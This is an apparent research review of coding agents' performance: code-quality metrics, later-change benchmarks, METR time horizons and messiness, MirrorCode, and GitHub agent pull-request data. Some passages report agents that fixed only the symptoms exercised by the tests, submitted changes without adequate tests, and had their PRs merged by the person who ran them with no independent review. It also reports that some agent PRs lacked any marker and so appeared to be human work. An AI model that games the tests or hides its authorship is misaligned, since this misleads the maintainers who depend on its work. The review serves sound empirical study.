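Newer models have hardly improved on this. Snorkel AI, which helps fund *SlopCode Bench*, runs a leaderboard for it. GPT-6 Astra leads with 16.3% (32 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5), and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 13.3%. Some of the difficulty may come from the tests, which cover edge cases that the agent must infer from the specification. Orlanski and colleagues checked that each problem was solvable in principle, but they report no human score.

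Other benchmarks carry code forward through the history of real projects. *SWE-CI* (2026) recalculates the requirements each round from the difference between the agent's current code and a target version. Orlanski and colleagues also cite a benchmark of 98 chained milestones, since renamed SWE-Milestone, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. Ding found names in this benchmark that agents could not have guessed, so its tests may account for part of the fall.

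### What static metrics measure

A static metric is a number that a program calculates from source code without running it. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. Cognitive complexity also rises with nesting, which readers find hard to follow. Other metrics count lines of code or measure the share of lines that duplicate code elsewhere.

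Orlanski and colleagues combined such counts into two scores. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

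Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and two functions of 25 lines each with a complexity of 4. Their masses are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%. If a developer splits the long function into four short ones, each with a complexity of 4, erosion falls to zero, even though the program does the same thing.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to a program's main function, raising its complexity from 13 to 92. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68 and a verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human repositories. That comparison is rough because it is between small new programs and established projects, some very large.

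### Did the metrics predict later failures?

The measured properties of earlier code mostly did not predict whether later changes to it would succeed. In CodeThread, none of the four complexity and size metrics for the first version predicted whether the human or the agent version would lead to success. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size, its complexity and the amount of other code that depended on it. None was associated with a later failure on code that had passed its earlier tests.

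A more direct test changes the quality of the code but not its behaviour. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in how many warnings a code analyser gave. Agents produced the second member of each pair, either by cleaning up messy code or by degrading clean code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version. Its success rate was the same on both, but on clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser and would have hoped for clean code to improve the success rate.

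| Study | What varied | Later success | Cost of later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | complexity and size of the first version | no clear link | not compared |
| Pan and colleagues | six properties of the earlier change | none predicted failure | lower if the change had touched functions needed next |
| Orlanski and colleagues | erosion | correlation −0.02 | correlation 0.17 |
| Trivedi and Schmitt | analyser warnings and complexity | no difference | 7–8% fewer tokens on clean code |

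In SlopCodeBench, program length predicted success and cost at the next checkpoint better than erosion did, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50 respectively. But programs grow as the checkpoints get harder, so length may only reflect how far the agent has got.

Prompts that improve the metrics don't necessarily improve results. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The metrics may reflect what makes code hard for people, rather than agents, to work with. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) notes that its quality score was calibrated on human effort, and that some constructions that slow people down might not bother an agent that looks up context with tools.

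### Agents as the later editors

In all of these experiments, an agent made the later change. A person might struggle with a function of complexity 92, which an agent can search in seconds, but might notice the disabled option at once. Patel and colleagues left out human editors because they could not recruit enough developers for so many tasks.

The closest evidence from human developers concerns older tools. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers extended a Java web application with or without an AI assistant, and other developers then added to the results without AI. The preregistered plan, *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), specified random assignment for the second group and measures that included completion time and test coverage. The trial found no clear evidence that code written with an assistant was easier to develop further, and any gain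 in speed was small and unreliable. Developers in the first group still wrote the program themselves, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote alone.

### Later tasks that fit the human design

CodeThread and the experiment by Pan and colleagues take their later tasks from the project's real history. The people who wrote the later changes and tests were working with the human-written version, which could put any other design at a disadvantage.

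In one case from Pan and colleagues, an agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The original developer defined `xrange` once for the whole file as an alias for its replacement, `range`. The agent corrected only the calls that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. When later commits from the project's history added code that used `xrange`, 8 of 10 tests crashed on the agent's version. Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent had fixed only a symptom. That is fair, but a contributor working on the agent's version would have discovered on the first run that `xrange` didn't exist, and written `range` instead.

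This bias doesn't explain the whole gap. Missing or mismatched names were involved in 26% of the inherited failures. When the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, the agents still solved 4.4 points fewer of the new tasks on their own code (95% interval 1.0 to 7.7). CodeThread limits the bias by fixing the functions' names and parameters. SlopCodeBench has no human design, so it avoids the bias but can't compare an agent's program with a human one for the same task.

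### If agents do the maintenance

Agents might eventually maintain code so cheaply that conventions meant for human readers matter less. Pan and colleagues' measurements give this argument some support. On tasks that the agents solved from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens when they started from their own code. If a messy repository raises the cost by less than a tenth, it might be reasonable to leave the mess in a project that only agents maintain.

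But cheap attempts are useful only if they succeed, and even the best combination of system and model in that experiment kept all tests passing through three small changes in only 24% of the sequences. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem, while the share of checkpoints solved fell. Some of the increase in cost is normal for a growing program.

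Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing, not by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. Three changes by agents are weak evidence for dropping such review, because design problems may take longer to appear and people may still have to read the code. The advice also assumes that a project has adequate tests for its earlier changes, and the agent in METR's first study rarely wrote adequate tests.

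## Time horizons and the effect of messy tasks

The experiments on later changes mostly used small tasks. Agents now also attempt jobs that would take a person days or weeks. The best-known measure of their ability to complete long tasks is METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Its tasks are mostly tidy, and programs score them. Its relevance to finished software therefore depends on how much worse agents do on messier tasks.

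### From timed humans to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take people up to 30 seconds, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The remaining seven are eight-hour research engineering problems.

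METR first timed people with relevant experience, mostly paid contractors, as they did the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no such times. Each agent then attempted every task about eight times, and an attempt counted as a success if it reached a threshold based on human performance.

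Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x).

Here *p* is the predicted success rate on a task that takes people time *t*. Fitting the formula to the agent's results gives *h*, the 50% time horizon, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero, so *p* is σ(0), or 50%.

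Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours. With an illustrative slope of *β* = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*). A 30-minute task then has a predicted success rate of 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. A shallower slope leaves the horizon where it is but changes everything else:

| Task length for a person | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
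| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |

The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds four times out of five, is 30 minutes for the steeper curve and 7.5 minutes for the shallower one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

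### Current values and their precision

METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original paper.

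Time-horizon estimates need error bars because they are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had reported 4 hours 49 minutes for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The two intervals overlap between 5.3 hours and 20 hours 25 minutes.

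The intervals are so wide because few tasks were long enough to test the agents' limits. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or longer and none takes more than 30 hours. When METR added a preview of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The November update has much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

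With so few long tasks, the choice of method also matters more. In a March 2026 analysis, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, because a few failures on trivial tasks had flattened the curve and raised its estimate for long tasks. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on the public research engineering problems.

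The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

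Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficulty rises with human time instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so progress from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizons of leading models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, so part of their rapid growth in those years may reflect the choice of scale.

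### Sixteen features of a messy task

Kwa and colleagues suspected that their tasks were tidier than real work. They listed 16 features that make work messy and that they expected to cause trouble for agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent for all tasks longer than the single steps, and the number present is the task's messiness score. Ten of the features are especially relevant to software projects:

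| Feature | Present if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | the task represents or comes from a real problem, and nobody has cut it down to an easier part |
| Not purely automatic scoring | a program can't do all of the scoring or check every rule |
| Implicit requirements | a solution could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its purpose, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unclear scoring | the agent lacks information about the criteria and so can't be sure of the best approach |
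| No means of verification | the agent has to do substantial work to check its own answer |
| Information seeking | the agent must find out things that nobody would expect it to know in advance |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |
| Irreversible mistakes | a below-average worker in the field could quite easily do permanent damage in the first half of the job |
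| Dynamic environment | things that affect success change even if the agent does nothing |
| Difficult counterfactuals | it is hard to tell whether the agent's own action caused an effect |

The other six are a limited resource, a starting state that is hard to restore, opponents who exploit weaknesses, real-time coordination, changes to the agent's own tools or code, and lasting improvement of the agent.

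None of the 16 messiness features is specifically about documentation, tests or maintainability, but several apply when a maintainer reviews the result. If the "10 MB" bug in the invented file-size library were real and hidden tests were the only grader, the task would score about 2, because it comes from real life and gives the agent no test to check its work against. If a maintainer also expected a new test, a corrected manual and use of the existing helper, but mentioned none of them, three more features would arguably apply (scoring by a person, implicit requirements and unclear scoring), raising the score for the same bug to about 5.

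METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

To separate messiness from length, they used the time-horizon curve to predict the success rate on each task from its length, and subtracted the prediction from the actual rate. They plotted this difference against the messiness score and fitted a straight line. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower relative to the prediction from length.

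### What the line implies for messier work

A task that scores 9 for messiness, the low end for a research paper, is 5.8 points above the average. The line predicts a success rate 47 percentage points (5.8 × 8.1) below that of an average task of the same length. An agent that completes half of the average tasks would complete only 3% of these.

For a task that scores 15, the same calculation gives minus 46%. A success rate can't be negative, so the straight line must bend somewhere, and the data don't show where. An alternative is to put messiness inside the curve for *p*, so that each point subtracts a fixed amount from the expression in brackets. Subtracting 0.324 per point matches the same loss of 8.1 points near a success rate of 50%. The two versions are almost the same for moderately messy tasks and then separate:

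| Messiness score | Straight line | Inside the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (average) | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 35% | 36% |
| 9 | 3% | 13% |
| 15 | −46% | 2% |

At a messiness score of 9, the second version gives a success rate more than four times that of the first. No task in the collection was messy enough to show which version is more accurate.

Even within the observed range, the line predicts success only roughly. Its R² is 0.25, so messiness accounts for only a quarter of the variation in success rates that task length does not explain. Two tasks with the same messiness score and the same length can have very different success rates. The messier tasks also tended to be longer, and hardly any short tasks were messy, so the effects of messiness and length are difficult to separate.

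Kwa and colleagues add that they chose features they expected to hurt the performance of the models of the time. This probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would with a neutral list of features, and the relationship may not hold for later models with different weaknesses.

Making a task messier can help an agent. In one of METR's tasks, the agent searches a folder of research papers for a fact in "the AR report". The researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the instructions. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With the original instructions, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file used "ARA report", and guessed. When the instructions didn't name the report, o1 searched more broadly.

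### Similar progress on messier tasks

Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates in both the messier and less messy groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau or much slower progress in the messier group.

That group is messy only compared with the rest of this collection, since even its messiest tasks scored 8 out of 16 for messiness. Programs also graded the work in both groups. The result is good evidence that modest messiness did not hold back progress. It is much weaker evidence about work that needs a reader's judgement, where METR's own reviews of agents' patches found most of the quality problems.

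The November update includes work of that kind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are very different from software maintenance, and the lack of any useful evaluations does not show whether models are getting closer to producing one. But the results do show that a model can do much better on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that need judgement.

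### Five-minute jobs that took contractors over an hour

The same 2025 paper includes a small experiment on real work in one of METR's own repositories, the code for analysing its evaluations. The researchers took five recent issues, one of which contained two separate jobs, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also gave some of them to outside contractors. Nobody selected the issues for automatic scoring. Instead, maintainers graded each solution as a pull request:

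- 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite;
- 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging;
- 0.75 if it had small flaws but could be merged;
- 1 if it could be merged as it was.

| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
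| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

(The models' scores are averages over several runs. The contractor's version of the second part of Issue 9 differed slightly.)

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten Python files, less than five minutes' work for a maintainer, but the models failed in all of about 30 runs. GPT-4o's average of 0.02 comes from a single run that earned 0.25.

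Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean knowledge that experienced employees have but most outside experts lack, and that the task description doesn't include. A maintainer remembers earlier bugs, knows where things are, and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. Code comments depend heavily on this knowledge because they are useful only if they explain what the code is for.

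Contractors often had to learn the project's tools and statistical methods before they could start. The models already knew these but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

At the time of the experiment, o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes. With a slope of 1, the formula gives it an 89% chance of success at a five-minute task and a 30% chance at a 93-minute task. It failed Issue 11 in all eight of its runs. That would be practically impossible if each run had an 89% chance of success, but with a 30% chance it would happen about 6% of the time, or more often if the runs tend to fail for the same reason. The contractor's time is therefore a better guide to how difficult the job was for o1. METR now advises readers to interpret horizons in a similar way, thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

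Dividing every horizon by 5 or 18 would be wrong, though. METR also timed contractors on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose official labels estimate how long an engineer who already knows the code would need. On four tasks labelled as less than 15 minutes, contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two labelled as one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, in line with the label. A newcomer has to learn the project only once, and that learning is a smaller share of the work on a long task. Both samples are tiny, but they suggest that familiarity with the code matters most for small tasks.

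Checking the agent's work also uses up most of the time saved on small jobs. Maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to grade a solution, although easier issues took less. If a maintainer can do the job in five minutes, even a flawless patch saves little time. Handing the review to contractors wouldn't have helped much, since they took 8 minutes per solution and agreed with one another far less than the maintainers did.

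### Long but tidy work in MirrorCode

The comment task is short and depends on unwritten knowledge. By contrast, *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, requires an agent to rebuild an entire existing program from scratch. This could take a person weeks or months, but the agent can look up or test almost everything it needs to know.

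The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression, cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent gets a program's documentation, some example tests and a copy that it can run on any input but not read. It has no internet access and never sees the source code, so it has to design the structure of the new program itself.

The grader runs hundreds or thousands of tests on the new program, whose output must match the original program's exactly. The task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test. The agent hasn't seen about a third of the tests, so it can't pass them all by storing a table of expected answers. Epoch AI scores the new program in a separate environment without the original, so the new program can't simply call it.

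Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they did not strictly solve the task, but Epoch AI treats them as near-perfect because the failure was an edge case in a niche command.

Opus 4.7 had the highest overall solve rate, 56%, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported at the end of June. The newsletter *Import AI* (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and solved only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. All models still failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. That 19-day run cost $2,600.

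On METR's list, a MirrorCode task would score a point for information seeking, because the agent has to explore an unfamiliar program. Few of the other features apply. The agent can run the example tests at any time, the scoring rule is explicit, nothing changes while the agent works, and it can undo most mistakes. Opus 4.7 nearly finished a job of at least two weeks, so length alone evidently didn't stop it. The contrast with the comment task is only suggestive, because the models that failed that task date from 2024 and newer ones might well succeed.

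Real projects rarely come with such a complete specification. In the file-size library, an agent could check whether "10 MB" is valid by typing it into the original program. A developer who adds a feature has no finished version to check and must decide what the feature should do.

MirrorCode also doesn't assess the quality of the code, so a solved task is a proof of concept on a very large scale.

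The original programs are open source, so models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised programs, and agents solved some that showed no sign of memorisation and failed some that did. Memorisation may therefore have helped the agents, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason they succeeded. The figure of 2 to 17 weeks is also an uncertain estimate, since its upper end is more than eight times its lower end.

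### Level and slope

Critics of METR's graph think agents' lower success on messier tasks should get the most attention. They have a point about how people read the graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes many posts that use it to suggest AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Most knowledge work is messier than the tasks in the graph, so a reader who takes the horizon literally will overestimate what an agent can take over.

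METR's authors agree that the horizons do not measure real work. One of the main authors wrote for METR that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to a model, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But this author considered the important results to be the long-run doubling time and the date it implied for tasks of one working month, not any particular model's horizon.

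The argument rests on the arithmetic of exponential growth. If an agent's horizon is *h* and doubles every *D* months, it reaches a target *H* after

*D* × log₂(*H* ÷ *h*) months.

If messiness makes the true time horizon *k* times shorter, it delays reaching any target horizon by *D* × log₂ *k*, where *D* is the doubling time. This delay is the same however far away the target is, whereas a longer doubling time lengthens the whole wait proportionally.

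In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1's time horizon was 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one working month (167 hours). With a doubling time of 218 days, reaching one month would take 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add one doubling, or 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years. Even the sevenfold reduction that METR roughly estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under maintainers' review would add only 1.7 years at 218 days per doubling.

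The result in this example depends on the gap between the agent's horizon and the target, which has since shrunk. A discount of *k* delays the forecast less than halving the growth rate does only if *k* is smaller than *H* ÷ *h*, the ratio of the target horizon to the agent's. That ratio was about 257 for o1 but is about 4 for an agent with a horizon of 40 hours, so any discount under discussion would now delay the forecast at least as much as halving the growth rate.

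Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, proposes a very large discount. At a success rate of 80%, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's graph are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Taking 33 as an illustration, the time from now until an agent reaches one working month would be:

| Horizon today | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
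|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 7 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 hours (33 times shorter) | 26 months | 51 months |

The slower trend adds less than eight months without the discount but more than two years with it, because the discount puts the target seven doublings away again. The slope therefore matters more to any forecast about messy work if one accepts the critics' view of the level.

It also matters whether the discount stays constant. METR's results suggest that it might. METR found similar trends for its two groups of tasks, and similar exponential growth in other fields, although their horizons differed. For example, the horizon for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

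Naam's figures suggest instead that the gap widened, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the graph would predict. The evidence is directly relevant because the tasks are real work, but it covers only four months at one company. The comparison also uses METR-style horizons that were inferred from a general index of AI capability, not measured on the same tasks.

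Neither side has the measurement that would settle the matter, a series of models tested over several years on very messy tasks with people judging the results. METR's maintainer study comes closest for software, but it covered only five models.

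## Agent pull requests in public repositories up to the merge decision

METR asked maintainers what they would do with an agent's patch, while GitHub's public records show what people did with hundreds of thousands of such patches. These records cover far more work than any experiment, but developers chose which tasks to give to an agent rather than assigning them at random. They also chose which results to submit, and often merged the results themselves.

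### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests (PRs) by five agents from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. Many studies of agents' real contributions use this dataset, mostly a subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. GitHub users star projects to show interest in them.

The researchers identified agents' PRs by traces that each product leaves. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, list the search terms, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, give the number of PRs for each agent:

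| Agent | Identifying trace | Records start | PRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | branch name begins with `codex/` | 16 May 2025 | 814,522 |
| GitHub Copilot | branch name begins with `copilot/`, opened by Copilot's account | 1 January 2025 | 50,447 |
| Cursor | branch name begins with `cursor/` | 1 January 2025 | 32,941 |
| Devin | opened by Devin's account | 24 December 2024 | 29,744 |
| Claude Code | description credits Claude as co-author | 24 February 2025 | 5,137 |

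Codex accounts for 87% of the PRs, although OpenAI released it only eleven weeks before the cut-off.

The dataset leaves out private code, other agents and projects that ban AI contributions. It also misses agent work that carries no marker. If a developer deletes the line crediting Claude, the PR looks like a person's work. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, found that agents had opened nearly all the PRs from its author's account, some without any marker. The other engineers used agents too, so their unmarked PRs may not have been human work either. AIDev's comparison set of 6,618 human PRs may also include unmarked agent work, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are.

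A trace doesn't prove that the agent wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues inspected the history of 325 merged agent PRs. The agent made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of the PRs, an agent and a person both contributed in 21.8%, and a person made all the substantive changes in 6.2%. The rest were unclear.

### Acceptance rates

The acceptance rate is the share of PRs that were merged, but studies differ on which PRs they include in the total. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) included PRs that were still open. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) counted only closed ones, as did *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which followed 489 Python repositories until 20 November 2025.

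| Author of the PR | All PRs, to August 2025 | Closed PRs, to August 2025 | Closed PRs in Python projects, to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% | 75.8% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| People | 76.8% | 82.6% | – |

Leaving out open PRs raises Copilot's merge rate by 12 percentage points, and the ranking of the agents below Codex varies between samples. Some of these rates depend heavily on a few projects. In the first version of AIDev, for example, Devin's 2,729 PRs to popular repositories went to only 130 repositories.

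The rates that put Codex slightly ahead of people come from different kinds of project. The human PRs are from repositories with at least 500 stars. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) applied the same threshold to agents and counted 6,774 merged PRs among 11,048 closed ones, or 61%. Codex's rate was about 71% after they removed PRs with no human comments. In comparable projects, agents as a group were therefore about 21 points behind people, and Codex was behind too. Subtracting the agent PRs in repositories with at least 500 stars from the larger set gives an acceptance rate of about 85% in repositories with 100 to 500 stars. In smaller projects, the person who runs the agent may more often be the one who decides whether to merge.

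*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 Claude Code PRs with 567 human PRs by the same developers in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent PRs and 91.0% of the human ones. This smaller gap of 7.2 points suggests that differences between contributors and projects account for much of the 21-point gap, although this sample covers only one agent.

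### Do agents get easier tasks?

Acceptance also varies by type of change. According to Ehsani and colleagues, people merged 84% of agents' documentation PRs, 79% of changes to continuous integration and 74% of build changes, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. In the popular repositories of the first AIDev version, Codex (88.6%) and Claude Code (85.7%) had higher acceptance rates for documentation PRs than people did (76.5%). Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's PRs in those repositories and 7.8% of people's, which raised Codex's overall acceptance rate.

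The mix of types doesn't explain the differences between agents, though. To test this, one can apply Codex's acceptance rate for each type to the types of work that Copilot did:

expected rate = sum over all types of (share of Copilot's PRs × Codex's acceptance rate).

The figures from Ehsani and colleagues give a result of about 83%, the same as Codex's actual rate, so Codex's 40-point lead over Copilot remains. However, the labels are so coarse that a bug fix can be a corrected typo or a week's work, and Codex may have received easier tasks within each type.

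### Filtering, repairs and self-merging

How people use each product probably matters more. Rahman and colleagues note that a Codex user starts a task and reviews the result before opening a PR, so the user can discard a bad attempt without leaving a record. Devin and Copilot open PRs from their own accounts, and Copilot opens them before finishing the work.

Suppose two agents each write ten patches, five of which are good. If the first agent's user discards four bad patches and submits the rest, maintainers merge five out of six, or 83%. If the second agent submits all ten, maintainers merge 50%, even though both agents wrote equally good code.

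The person who screens an agent's work before submitting it often also decides whether to merge it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the submitter had merged 77.5% of the merged agent PRs, compared with 57.6% of the merged human PRs. An owner who merges their own agent's work may know the project better than anyone, but no second person has to approve the change.

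Human review of agent PRs has become more common since the period AIDev covers. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent PRs without any human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the human-PR level of about 14% by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agent PRs, the only person who examined the code was the one who invoked the agent. Agent PRs get more independent review than human PRs if that person counts as a reviewer, and less otherwise.

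People also repair agents' work before they merge it. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged PRs and found that the agent had revised its work after feedback in 7.7% and reviewers had added their own commits in another 7.7%. These repairs commonly dealt with missing tests, continuous integration or project conventions rather than the core function. They were frequent for Copilot (29 of 49 PRs) and almost absent for Codex (1 of 167). The audit by Rahman and colleagues found more human work, probably because it also counted changes by the developer who ran the agent.

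Revision is common in human PRs too. Watanabe and colleagues found further commits after the first submission in 45.1% of merged Claude Code PRs and 41.5% of merged human ones. Of the revised agent PRs, 47.7% needed bug fixes and 29.0% needed documentation changes. The acceptance rate therefore applies to the final version of a PR, which may differ from the agent's first draft.

### Tests in agents' pull requests

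*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 532 Java and 4,350 Python PRs from AIDev. Of these, 4,387 changed code outside the test files, and 49.6% of those also changed tests. In the whole sample, 1,983 PRs added tests, 1,500 modified existing ones, and 812 did both.

Missing tests were evidently not a major obstacle to merging, so a merged PR can't be assumed to contain tests. In the study, maintainers merged 77% of the code changes without test changes (1,692 of 2,211) and 62% of those with them (1,346 of 2,176). The PRs with tests may have been larger or gone to stricter projects, so the difference isn't evidence that tests discouraged maintainers from merging.

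To find out whether any test ran the new code, the researchers measured

diff coverage = added lines that a test executes ÷ all added lines that can be executed.

They did this for merged PRs in the 10 Java and 34 Python repositories that they could build. Where the agent had changed tests, they ran the test suite once with those changes and once without.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged PRs measured | 213 | 1,664 |
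| Diff coverage by existing tests | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| PRs with test changes by the agent | 64 | 605 |
| Their diff coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their diff coverage with these changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| PRs in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In the PRs with test changes, the agents' own tests supplied about 18% of the final coverage in Java and 28% in Python, and existing tests supplied the rest. In 64.8% of all Python PRs, no existing test ran any of the changed lines.

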